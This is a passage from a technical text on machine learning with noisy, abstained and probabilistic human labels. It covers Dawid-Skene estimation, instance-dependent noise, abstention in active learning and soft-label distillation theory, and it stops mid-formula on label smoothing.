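Dawid and Skene showed that error rates can be estimated from the labels alone, provided several annotators label the same items. Each annotator has her own transition matrix, and the annotators make their mistakes independently once the correct class is fixed. Let πₖ be the share of items in class k, and θⱼ(k, l) the probability that annotator j answers l when the class is k. The probability of all the recorded labels is then

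∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer for item i. The aim is to find the class shares and matrices that make this product as large as possible. As *Peerannot* (2024), a paper on a software library for crowdsourced labels, sets it out, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's class.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count. The counts give the share of each class, and show how often each annotator gave each answer to items of each class.
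3. Use those figures and Bayes' rule to work out a probability for each class of each item.
4. Return to the second step with the probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat until the likelihood stops improving.

This alternation is an instance of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Suppose that after a few rounds one annotator appears to be right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, on both cats and dogs, and that the two classes are equally common. If the first annotator labels a photograph as a dog and the other two label it as a cat, the weight for dog is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for cat is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of dog is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the annotators chose cat.

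Dawid and Skene's algorithm may miss the best estimates, although they called it "a slow but sure way" to find them. The likelihood can have several peaks, and the algorithm may stop at one that isn't the highest. The statistician Michael Jordan and his co-authors make this objection and propose a two-stage method, in which a separate calculation supplies a better starting point than the majority vote.

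One of the wrong peaks comes from swapping "cat" and "dog" in all the inferred true answers and assuming that every annotator is usually wrong, which leaves the annotators' labels exactly as probable as before. Only the assumption that people do better than chance rules this out. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical modelling language Stan, builds that assumption into the prior beliefs about each annotator.

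The method also has many parameters to estimate. With ten classes, each annotator's matrix has a hundred entries, and fifty labelled pictures are too few to estimate them reliably. *Peerannot* includes a variant that sorts annotators into a few clusters, each with a shared matrix. The method cannot work at all if each item has only one label, because no two annotators have then labelled the same item.

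The assumption that annotators err independently matters most for the blurred photograph. Suppose that ten annotators, each right 80 per cent of the time, split seven to three in favour of dog. The odds for dog are then 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1, a probability of 0.996, whereas the vote share would give 0.7. The method also counts a mistake that all ten share as ten separate pieces of evidence, so it would give a high probability to the wrong label for the 89 news stories that every Upwork worker got wrong.

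Later models let items differ in difficulty. In one from 2009 named GLAD, which *Peerannot* also covers, the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼβᵢ))

where αⱼ is her ability and βᵢ is, despite the usual term "difficulty", higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time on an item with β = 1, and 60 per cent of the time when β = 0.2. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, go further. They found that Dawid and Skene's model does not reproduce the distribution of real ratings, which in turn biases training, and they added terms for how difficult an item is, how well it separates good annotators from bad ones and how easily people can guess it.

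### Human errors depend on the picture

Much of the research on noisy labels used artificial noise. Researchers flipped labels in a clean dataset according to a chosen matrix, then tested which training methods still worked well. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared this artificial noise with the errors of real people. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square and fall into ten classes, including cat, dog, truck and ship. Workers received three cents per batch of ten pictures. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, stores their answers alongside the original labels.

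A single worker's label was wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three was wrong 9 per cent of the time. All three labels were correct for just under 60 per cent of the pictures. The figure would have been 56 per cent if errors had been independent and equally likely on every picture, so the mistakes clustered somewhat on certain pictures.

Some of that clustering is by class. Workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than with anything else, and mistook animals mostly for other animals. A single matrix for the whole dataset can represent this pattern. To test whether one matrix was enough, Wei and colleagues used the internal features of a network trained on the clean labels to sort each class's pictures into five groups of similar appearance. They then compared the workers' errors in each group with artificial errors that had the same average matrix.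 For deer, for example, the human errors differed between groups, while the artificial errors looked similar in all five.

A statistical test rejected the idea that human errors depend only on the class, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. The p-value overstates the evidence, because the test repeated the comparison ten times with altered copies of the same pictures and treated the results as independent. The conclusion is still almost certainly right, and it fits the pictures the annotators saw, since some of the small pictures of deer are clear and others are brown smudges.

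The next step was to train a ResNet-34, a standard image network of the time, on different versions of the labels. The figures are accuracy on clean test pictures, in per cent:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Standard training | Forward correction | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| One worker per picture | 17.2 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 95.2 |
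| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 |

DivideMix picks out the labels that look clean and treats the remaining pictures more or less as unlabelled. It also uses two networks and blends pictures during training, so part of its lead does not come from handling noise, as the first row shows. Even so, it lost only about three points in the worst case, compared with fifteen for standard training. The worst case is artificial, since building it required knowing which labels were wrong.

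Artificial noise with the same average matrix was much easier to handle. On the 40 per cent set, standard training scored 9.0 points higher with artificial errors than with human ones, and forward correction scored 7.1 points higher. Forward correction assumes that every picture in a class has the same error rates, which is true of the artificial errors. Yet these figures imply that it gained almost nothing over standard training on those errors, compared with about two points on human ones. Its poor results must therefore also have another cause, perhaps the way it estimates the matrix.

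Networks tend to fit correct labels first and wrong ones later, and methods that treat examples with a small loss as correctly labelled depend on this order. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised wrong labels more readily when people had produced them than when the errors were random. A person may label a deer "horse" because it looks like one, so the network can find features in the picture that fit the wrong label. It finds no such features when a random error labels a clear picture of a horse "ship".

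### Using confidence scores to learn item-dependent noise

If every picture can have its own transition matrix, a dataset with one label per picture has far more unknowns than data. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, add one number to each label to make the problem solvable. It is the probability that the label is correct:

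r = P(Y = ỹ | Ỹ = ỹ, X = x)

This is close to what an annotator expresses when she is "70 per cent sure", but it runs in the opposite direction from the matrix. The matrix starts from the correct class and gives the chance of each label, whereas the score starts from the label and gives the chance that it is correct. Bayes' rule connects them. For a picture with the label i,

Tᵢᵢ(x) = r · P(Ỹ = i | x) / P(Y = i | x)

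A classifier trained on the recorded labels can estimate the numerator. The denominator is the clean probability that the network is being trained to estimate, so Berthon and colleagues use the network's current estimate and update it after every pass through the data.

The formula can be checked against the earlier example, where the true probability is 0.9 and the recorded one is 0.74. A label of "dog" is then correct with probability 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. With that score, the formula gives 0.973 × 0.74/0.9 = 0.8, which is the annotator's actual hit rate. For a blurred photograph, the score might be 0.7, the recorded probability 0.5 and the true one 0.6. The formula then gives 0.58, so annotators would miss about 42 per cent of the dogs in similar photographs.

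The score covers only the class that the annotator named. For the other diagonal entries of the matrix, the method uses the average over pictures that did receive those labels. It fills in the remaining entries with

Tᵢⱼ(x) = αᵢⱼ · (1 − Tᵢᵢ(x))

Here αᵢⱼ is the share of errors on class i in which the annotator chooses class j, and it is the same for every picture. Berthon and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of two bird species that differ in tail shape. Errors are more likely when the tail is hidden, but people confuse the same two species in every such picture. The assumption is less convincing when pictures of one class are mistaken for different classes, as when one dog looks like a cat and another looks like a fox. Estimating the αᵢⱼ also requires anchor points, which are items whose true class is practically certain.

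On an artificial dataset, the method kept its accuracy at noise levels where the accuracy of competing methods fell sharply, even after the researchers added large random errors to the scores. Those errors averaged zero before the researchers cut the scores off at 0 and 1. The experiment did not test the errors of an annotator who is consistently overconfident.

None of the confidence scores came from annotators. For two sets of photographs, a calibrated classifier produced both the labels and the scores. The most realistic test used Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping sites with labels taken automatically from the surrounding text. There the scores came from a classifier trained on clean labels, of which Clothing1M has about 50,000. The method reached 73.4 per cent accuracy, against 70.1 for the best rival and 60.6 for ordinary forward correction, but some of that advantage probably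 came from the clean labels used to produce the scores. Whether annotators' own confidence scores would work as well depends on how well calibrated the annotators are.

The networks in the Clothing1M test had been pre-trained on ImageNet, so handling noise still mattered in 2020 even with pre-training. But those networks and ResNet-34 are small by current standards. Models with far more pre-training may need fewer labels for a new task and be less affected by wrong ones, or their greater capacity may let them fit wrong labels faster. The percentages from 2020 and 2021 are therefore not reliable estimates for such models.

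### Seventy votes for cat

Everything so far depends on treating minority answers as errors. Suppose that a hundred people label a photograph and 70 of them say "cat". It could be a clear picture of a cat, labelled by people who are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Or the picture could be so ambiguous that, of all the photographs that look like it, 70 per cent show cats, and the annotators could be reporting that faithfully between them. With uniform noise at a rate of ε, the true probability of cat that fits the votes is (0.7 − ε)/(1 − 2ε):

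| Assumed error rate | True probability of cat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 per cent | 0.75 |
| 20 per cent | 0.83 |
| 30 per cent | 1.00 |

All four rows predict the same 70 votes for "cat". Asking 10,000 people would not help, because 7,000 votes for "cat" would fit every row equally well. This is an identification problem, in which the data determine a combination of two quantities but cannot separate them.

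If a label of (0.7, 0.3) comes from annotators' errors, noise correction should replace it with (1, 0). If the picture is ambiguous, the same correction gives the label a certainty that nobody had. On such pictures, a network that learns to answer 0.99 has more than twice the average loss of one that learns to answer 0.7.

Dawid and Skene's method always attributes disagreement to annotators' errors. If annotators are right 70 per cent of the time and vote 70 to 30 for cat, the method gives odds of about 500 trillion to one in favour of cat. GLAD can attribute the split to a difficult picture instead of careless annotators, but it still treats the picture as having one correct class, and the odds are just as extreme.

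Information from outside the vote can help decide between the two explanations. If the same 30 people dissent on picture after picture, they are probably making errors. A project that has some items with known answers can also measure how often annotators get them wrong. But the CIFAR-10N results show that errors depend on the picture, so a rate measured on clear photographs will be too low for blurred ones. The true class is also hardest to verify on blurred photographs, where the choice between the two explanations matters most.

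Ambiguous cases are not rare. Gala cites an audit in which a dermatologist examined 504 photographs from a collection of skin conditions and found 3.4 per cent wrongly labelled. Another 25.5 per cent were compatible with their label but did not clearly establish it, and some of those patients would have needed further tests. A correction that treated both groups as annotator error would be wrong about most of these photographs.

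Some errors in the benchmark datasets are errors only by convention. Wei and colleagues collected a second set of labels for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and counted 40 per cent of the new labels as wrong. For example, workers wrote "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish", and a transition matrix cannot distinguish such labels from mistakes.

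### Annotators who may decline to answer

An annotator who is allowed to leave items blank doesn't have to guess when she is unsure. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) proved in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* that under certain conditions a blank can be more useful than a label, even though it names no class.

The simplest setting has one dimension. An example is a series of images in which a computer gradually turns a cat's face into a dog's, with a position x that runs from 0 to 1. The correct answer is "dog" beyond some boundary θ*. The learning program can query any position any number of times, and each time the annotator answers "cat", answers "dog" or declines. The aim is to locate θ* to within a distance ε using as few queries as possible.

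Yan and colleagues study three conditions on the annotator. The weakest is that she never becomes less likely to decline as the image gets closer to the boundary, and that her answers, when she gives one, are wrong at most half the time. The next condition sets limits at a distance Δ from the boundary:

- She declines with probability at most 1 − f(Δ), where f never falls as Δ grows.
- Her answers are wrong with probability at most ½(1 − CΔ^β), where C and β are constants, so at the boundary itself they may be coin tosses.

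The strictest condition requires the refusal rate to equal 1 − f(Δ), where Δ is the distance from the boundary, and to rise noticeably as Δ shrinks. Specifically, if one distance is at most two thirds of another, f must be smaller at the shorter distance by at least a fixed proportion.

The number of questions depends on which condition holds. The bounds below leave out logarithmic factors, and the last column takes f(Δ) = Δ^α:

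| Conditions on the annotator | Questions that suffice | With f(Δ) = Δ^α |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and errors stay within the limits | ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2) | ε^(−α−2β) |
| Refusals also rise steadily towards the boundary | 1 / f(ε/2) | ε^(−α) |

If α and β are both 1, halving ε multiplies the number of questions by eight in the first case and by two in the second. Yan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case, at least when α is at most 2. The error exponent β does not appear in the second row because the program can find the boundary from the refusals alone.

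The reason is easiest to see close to the boundary. With α, β and C all equal to 1, at a distance of 0.01 the annotator answers only 1 per cent of the time, and 49.5 per cent of her answers are wrong. Detecting that slight lean towards the correct class takes roughly 10,000 answers, and therefore about a million questions. At a distance of 0.02 she answers 2 per cent of the time. Telling these two answer rates apart takes only about a thousand questions, and shows which point is closer to the boundary.

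The algorithm is a cautious form of binary search. It keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly queries the annotator at three points, one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way across. If the annotator answers significantly more often at the first point than at the middle one, the boundary cannot lie to the left of the first point, and the algorithm discards that quarter. It does the same on the right. It also compares the numbers of "cat" and "dog" answers, and acts on whichever comparison becomes conclusive first, so it does not need to be given α, β or the annotator's reliability.

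The advantage disappears when the refusal rate is constant around the boundary. In one of the paper's examples, the annotator declines 68 per cent of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, an interval that contains the boundary. Her refusals then don't show where in the interval the boundary lies, so the program must rely on her unreliable answers.

Yan and colleagues argue that a wrong label may mislead a program but a refusal never does. This holds under their weakest condition, which real annotators can violate. Someone who has never seen a Pekinese may decline to label a sharp photograph of one, even though the image is far from the boundary between cats and dogs. A program that took her refusals as a sign that the boundary was near would search in the wrong place. The theory also requires independent responses each time a question is repeated. A thousand different people might provide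 these, but one person shown the same image a thousand times will not.

In *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) assume that a refusal is permanent, uses up part of a fixed budget of questions, and may result from a gap in the annotator's knowledge. Their program trains a classifier and also estimates how likely the annotator is to decline each item. A refusal raises the estimated refusal rate for that item and similar ones, and an answer lowers it.

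The program then chooses the item x that maximises

1 − r(x)² − (1 − r(x))² · Σₖ pₖ(x)²

where r is the estimated refusal rate and pₖ the estimated probability of class k. For an item that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the score is 0.5 if the annotator is sure to answer and 0 if she is sure to decline. It peaks at 0.67 when she has a one in three chance of declining, because either response then also teaches the program something about her. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this strategy achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible average value of their measure of information. That measure counts knowledge of the annotator's refusals as well as knowledge of the classes, so the guarantee is not one about accuracy.

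Yan and colleagues treat a refusal as evidence about where the class boundary lies. Nguyen and colleagues treat beliefs about the classes and beliefs about refusals as independent, so in their model a refusal never changes the classifier. Which view is closer to the truth depends on why the annotator declined, and neither a blank field nor an "unsure" mark in a chest X-ray dataset records the reason. Belief functions can represent the lack of a choice by putting all the weight on "cat or dog", but they don't represent its cause.

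### What goes missing with the refused items

Many projects delete unlabelled items before training. This is harmful because annotators don't decline items at random but decline hard ones more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs are blurred, and an annotator labels every sharp one but declines 150 of the blurred ones. Deleting those 150 reduces the blurred share from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent (50 of 850), though 20 per cent of the photographs the classifier receives in use will still be blurred.

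Statisticians know this mismatch between training and later use as covariate shift. If the annotator's refusals depend only on how the picture looks, the labels that remain are still in the right proportions for pictures of each kind, and the classifier merely has too few blurred examples to learn from. It is worse when refusals also depend on the true class, because then

P(Y = k | x, answered) ∝ P(Y = k | x) · P(answered | Y = k, x)

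Suppose that half the blurred animals are dogs, and that the annotator recognises and labels 60 per cent of the blurred dogs but only 20 per cent of the blurred cats. Dogs then make up three quarters of the labelled blurred pictures. Although every label is correct, a classifier trained on these pictures learns that a blurred animal has a 0.75 probability of being a dog, when the true probability is 0.5.

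Berthon and colleagues demonstrated the first effect with a program that discarded difficult examples automatically. They arranged points from three classes in concentric rings and gave points nearer the top a higher chance of a wrong label. They then trained a network only on the examples with the smallest loss, a common defence against noise. By the tenth pass through the data, the half it selected came mainly from the clean region at the bottom. An annotator who declines to label difficult examples makes a similar selection before training begins.

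Checking the quality of the labels will not expose the problem, because removing difficult items raises the share of correct labels among those that remain. *Peerannot* warns that this gives no guarantee about how well a model trained on them will predict. Deleting the photographs also deletes the record of where the annotator declined to answer. Yan and colleagues' algorithm needs that record to find the boundary, and Nguyen and colleagues' program needs it to avoid using its budget on questions she will not answer.

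## Doubt written as a probability

An annotator who is 70 per cent sure of "dog" can do more than guess or decline. If the form accepts probabilities, she can enter 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, and a network can train on those numbers as a soft label. The argument for collecting such labels has four premises:

1. Annotators hold graded beliefs, which a probability can describe.
2. A hard label discards them.
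3. If the target equals the true class probabilities, the loss keeps the same average as with hard labels and varies less.
4. The doubt that annotators state comes close enough to those probabilities.

The statement about variance is a theorem. The other three concern people and labelling forms, and any of them can fail.

### Whether a belief about one photograph is a probability

People's beliefs seem to come in degrees. Troiano and colleagues' annotators agreed no better than chance on the labels they felt least sure of, and much better on those they felt surest of, so their confidence ratings were informative. But this shows only that people can tell more doubt from less, and writing the doubt as 0.7 assumes a good deal more than that.

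The animal in a blurred photograph is already either a cat or a dog. *Uncertain data in learning* (Destercke, 2022) argues that doubt about a label usually concerns a fixed value like this rather than a random process, so there is no reason in advance to prefer a probability as the description. The classic defence of probabilities comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a person's probability as a price. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the animal is a dog. An annotator whose probability is 0.7 would buy or sell it at 70p. If she would also pay 50p for a ticket on cat, she would spend £1.20 on two tickets that can only pay £1 between them, so her prices have to add up to £1. Peter Walley, whom Destercke cites for the opposing view, allowed the buying and selling prices to differ, which a single probability cannot show. An annotator who knows little about blurred animals might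 pay at most 60p for the dog ticket and sell it for no less than 80p.

Judging a soft label also requires a true probability to compare it with. In the mathematics below, this is P(Y = dog | x), the share of dogs among all photographs that look to the classifier like the one being labelled. An annotator's 0.7 is a good target if about 70 per cent of those photographs show dogs, whether or not this one does.

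A hard label does not record how sure the annotator was, so a guess looks the same as a confident answer. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) note in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* that adding annotators may not recover this information, since people who are each 51 per cent sure of one class will all choose that class.

### The same average loss with less variance

The theory of soft labels comes mostly from research on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher" network instead of hard labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) examines why this helps, and its central result applies equally to a human teacher.

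Write ℓ(Y, f(X)) for the loss of a classifier f on a photograph X whose class is Y. The classifier's expected loss on new photographs is

R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] = E[Σₖ P(Y = k | X) · ℓ(k, f(X))]

The second expression weights the loss for each class by its true probability, which is exactly what a perfect soft label does for one photograph. The average loss over a training set therefore has the same expected value whether the labels are the true probabilities or hard labels drawn at random from them. The variance, however, splits into two parts:

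Var[ℓ(Y, f(X))] = Var[E(ℓ | X)] + E[Var(ℓ | X)]

The first part of the variance comes from differences between photographs, and it is the only part that remains with soft labels. The second part comes from the random choice of class for each hard label, and it can never be negative. This split is the law of total variance, a textbook formula, and *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) describes the result as a direct consequence of it.

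Suppose the true probability of dog is 0.7 and the network gives it 0.6. The loss is 0.511 if the label is "dog" and 0.916 if it is "cat". The average, 0.63, is also the soft-label loss. With a hard label, the loss varies around that average with a variance of

0.7 × 0.3 × (0.916 − 0.511)² ≈ 0.0345

The soft label removes all of this. How much there is to remove depends on the network's confidence:

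| Network's probability for dog | Loss if the label is "dog" | Loss if the label is "cat" | Variance added by the hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.0345 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.151 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.014 |

At 0.5 the two losses are equal, so it makes no difference which label is given. The clear photograph of the spaniel has only one possible label, so there is no variance to remove there either. Menon and colleagues prove that the variances are equal only in these two cases.

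The benefit is easier to see in individual training steps. When the network predicts 0.6 for dog, the upward push on the dog score averages 0.1 with either kind of label, but with randomly drawn hard labels it has a standard deviation of 0.46. The network would need to average the push over about 21 similar photographs to reduce that standard deviation to 0.1, the size of the mean push.

### What the lower variance is worth

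Menon and colleagues relate the variance of a fixed classifier's loss to the performance of a trained one through an upper bound on the expected loss. The bound includes a penalty for having only N examples, which shrinks as the variance falls. But a classifier with a smaller upper bound can still have a higher expected loss, so reducing the variance does not guarantee a better trained classifier.

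They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true probabilities. The data came from two overlapping ten-dimensional bell curves, one for each class. They trained a logistic regression on between 5 and 500 examples, repeating the experiment 100 times at each size. The classifier trained on true probabilities was noticeably more accurate than the one trained on hard labels when examples were few, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why distillation helps* (2020), the advantage also grew when the classes overlapped more. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, likewise found soft labels most promising for small samples, and for data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

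Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, prove a much sharper separation. They assume that the true probabilities follow a logistic model,

P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x·w*))

where x lists d features and w* holds the weight of each. With exact soft labels, every example gives a linear equation for the weights. A label of 0.7, for instance, means that x·w* equals ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Once there are more examples than features, and the examples are not redundant, training recovers w* exactly. With hard labels drawn from the same probabilities, the weights that fit the data best differ from w*.

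The size of the remaining error depends on the training method. Ordinary gradient descent on a logistic regression treats all directions in the feature space alike, so its extra loss with n examples is at least of the order of (d − 1)/n, even if only s of the d features matter. Ghosh and colleagues show that writing each weight as a product of two parameters reduces the extra loss to the order of s log d / n. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 hard labels, the two expressions are about 0.01 and 0.0007, ignoring constants. A project could therefore get part of the benefit of soft labels from a better-suited algorithm instead.

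The exact recovery requires every soft label to be exactly right. If annotators round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, the equations become inconsistent and can only be solved approximately.

Even perfect targets do not always help. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of linear regression, where the targets are quantities rather than classes. When there are more examples than parameters, the best possible teacher is the true model, and distillation cannot beat direct supervision. When there are fewer, a well-chosen teacher reduces the student's error. Large neural networks often have more parameters than examples, though they are far from linear.

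### Random draws and best guesses

A sceptic could argue that there is no need to ask annotators for probabilities. If hard labels give the right loss on average, a network trained on enough of them will learn the same probabilities.

This is correct for labels that really are random draws. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a program samples several answers to each question from a language model and uses the share of wrong ones as a soft target. With m questions and N sampled answers to each, the sampling noise in the paper's bound is proportional to 1/√(mN). A thousand photographs with ten random draws each would therefore have the same sampling noise as ten thousand photographs with one draw each. The second set would usually be the better choice, because it also covers more photographs.

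Some labels are random draws in the required sense. If each animal's owner, who knows what it is, supplies the label, then 70 per cent of the photographs that look like the blurred one will be labelled "dog". Labels given to X-rays from a later biopsy are random draws in the same sense. Both kinds of label record what was there, regardless of how the picture looked to anyone.

An annotator who has only the photograph is in a different position. The form asks for her best guess, and at 70 per cent her best guess is "dog" every time. Her thousand labels for a thousand such photographs all say "dog", so the loss keeps falling as the network's probability approaches 1. The two kinds of label lead to different places:

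| True probability of dog | Network's answer after many random draws | Network's answer after many best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

With more data, the answers in the second column become more accurate and those in the third become more extreme. When the network's answer for the blurred photographs reaches 0.999, its average loss on the real animals is 2.07, whereas an answer of 0.7 would give a loss of 0.61.

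Annotators give their best guesses rather than random draws from their beliefs, even when several people label the same image. Collins and colleagues make this criticism of CIFAR-10H, whose soft labels are vote shares. These shares equal the average belief only by coincidence. Suppose annotators' beliefs that an image shows a dog are normally distributed around 70 per cent. For 70 per cent of them to say "dog", the standard deviation would have to be about 38 percentage points, so many of them would have to be almost certain one way or the other.

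Advocates of soft labels tend to overlook that a well-informed annotator's best guess is always the likelier class. In this example, a single random draw gives that class only 70 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven draws gives it about 92 per cent of the time. If a project needs only the likelier class and not its probability, the network therefore learns faster from best guesses than from verified outcomes. The sceptic is wrong only if someone will use the network's probabilities, for example to decide which patients need a second test.

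### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Asking for probabilities brings its own danger. If annotators say 0.9 where 0.7 is right, the network converges to 0.9. The extra loss per photograph is the divergence between the true probabilities and the stated ones:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

This figure is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Further labelling by the same annotators would not reduce it, because the network already reproduces their answers perfectly.

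Menon and colleagues put both effects into one inequality. Let q(x) be the soft label for x, let p*(x) be the true class probabilities, and let R̃ be the average loss over N examples when the q(x) are the targets. For any loss with an upper limit,

E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ (1/N) · Var[Σₖ qₖ(X) · ℓ(k, f(X))] + C · (E‖q(X) − p*(X)‖)²

where C is a constant. The first term vanishes as N grows, and the second does not depend on N at all. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the network's probabilities stay away from zero, and Menon and colleagues say themselves that the bound may be loose. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* derives another bound that grows as the soft labels move away from the true ones.

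Whether miscalibrated soft labels are useful depends on the alternative. A target of 0.9 is better than best guesses, which drive the network towards 1, but it is better than random draws only while data are scarce. By a standard approximation, fitting d weights to n random draws adds d/(2n) nats of loss per item, provided the model has the right form and n is much larger than d. If annotators say 0.75 instead of 0.7, their error adds 0.0064 nats per item, so for a model with 100 weights, random draws would give a lower loss after roughly 7,800 labels. If the annotators say 0.9, the formula gives only about 325 labels. The approximation is unreliable for so few, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

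Correctly judging which class is likelier does not prevent this problem. Menon and colleagues built artificial teachers whose probabilities were always on the correct side of 0.5 and differed only in how distorted they were. Some teachers turned 0.7 into more than 0.9, and others moved it almost to 0.5. Students were most accurate with the undistorted teacher, and their accuracy fell as the distortion grew in either direction. With real networks on CIFAR-100, deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond a depth of 14 layers both their probabilities and their students got worse.

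An exaggerated probability is easy to correct if the amount of exaggeration is known. Dividing the log-odds by about 2.6 turns 0.9 back into 0.7. This operation is called temperature scaling, and distillation researchers routinely apply it to overconfident teacher models. The right divisor is harder to find for human annotators, because finding it requires items with verified answers and people may exaggerate by different amounts on different items. Experiments on people are needed to determine how well calibrated annotators are.

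Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can make poor training targets. If 70 per cent of a set of sharp sledge-dog photographs show huskies, a novice who cannot tell the breeds apart is perfectly calibrated when she labels every photograph "husky, 0.7", yet the true probability for each one is close to 0 or 1. A network trained on her labels would predict 0.7 for every photograph, with an average log loss of 0.61 nats, while training on a breeder's hard labels could bring the loss almost to zero. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend that targets reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, such as the doubt that a blurred picture causes.

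### An early test with three pharmacists

In 2014, Quang Nguyen, Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht at the University of Pittsburgh published one of the first attempts to train a classifier on experts' own probabilities, *Learning classification models with soft-label information*. The task was to raise an alert when a patient might be developing a dangerous immune reaction to the blood thinner heparin. Nguyen's thesis, *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators* (2014), gives the full account.

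Three clinical pharmacists each reviewed the same 377 cases from the records of heart-surgery patients. They scored the risk from 0 to 100 and separately said whether they agreed or disagreed with an alert, strongly or weakly. The models had to predict agreement of either strength, which counted as the positive class. The researchers trained them on between 20 and 250 cases, tested them on other cases, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

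The obvious method, fitting a linear model directly to the stated probabilities, did worse than ordinary training on the yes-or-no labels for all three pharmacists. Nguyen then kept the order of the probabilities and discarded their values. If a pharmacist gave patient i a higher risk than patient j, the model's score w·x should be higher for i as well. The method chooses the weights w that minimise

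Q(w) + B · Σᵢ ηᵢ + C · Σᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ

Here Q(w) penalises large weights, ηᵢ measures how badly the model misses the yes-or-no label of case i, and ξᵢⱼ measures how badly it misses the order of cases i and j. B and C set the balance between the two kinds of mistake. This method and its variants gave the best results for two of the pharmacists and matched ordinary training for the third. The gains were largest when there were few training cases.

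Comparing every pair among 250 cases takes more than 31,000 comparisons. One variant sorts the cases into five bins by stated risk and requires each case to fall on the correct side of the four boundaries between bins. This takes 1,000 comparisons and works about as well.

The kind of error discussed above does not change the order of the cases. An annotator who turns 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.9 exaggerates both, but still ranks them correctly. Nguyen also added random errors of 5, 15 and 30 per cent to artificial probabilities on five public datasets. Direct fitting beat hard labels when the errors were small but did worse than hard labels on some datasets when the errors were large, while the ranking methods stayed ahead throughout. However, a ranking score is not a probability, so this use of stated doubt gives up the calibrated output that soft labels are supposed to provide.

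Nguyen blames the failure of direct fitting on inconsistent and badly calibrated estimates. The third pharmacist, for whom probabilities helped least, gave an average risk of 0.48 to the patients who deserved an alert and 0.39 to the rest, with a wide overlap. But estimating a risk is different from deciding whether it warrants an alert. A pharmacist may reasonably want an alert for one patient at a risk of 40 per cent and not for another at the same risk, depending on what else is wrong with them. The test also scored every model against the pharmacists' own yes-or-no answers, without checking which patients developed the reaction. It therefore shows that the stated risks were a poor guide to the pharmacists' decisions, but does not establish how well calibrated those risks were.

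### Softening, weighting and smoothing

Researchers also use an annotator's doubt in ways that look similar in code but have different results. One is to keep the hard label and give it a lower weight. If the annotator is 70 per cent sure of "dog", the loss becomes −0.7 ln p, where p is the network's probability for dog. This loss is still smallest when p is 1, so the weight slows the network's progress towards certainty without changing the prediction it is trained towards. At a prediction of 0.8, a soft label of 0.7 pushes the score for dog down by 0.1, whereas the weighted label pushes it up by 0.14.

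Weights do change the result when similar photographs have conflicting labels. Suppose seven annotators say "dog" with 70 per cent confidence and three say "cat" with 60 per cent confidence. The weighted labels add up to 4.9 for dog and 1.8 for cat, so the network converges to a probability of 4.9/6.7, or 0.73, for dog, compared with 0.70 when every vote counts equally. As soft labels, the same ten answers average 0.61 for dog, because the annotators who chose "dog" also gave cat a 30 per cent chance.

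Label smoothing is the other common substitute, and it involves no annotator's doubt at all. It mixes every hard label with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

smoothed label = (1 − α) · hard label + α/K

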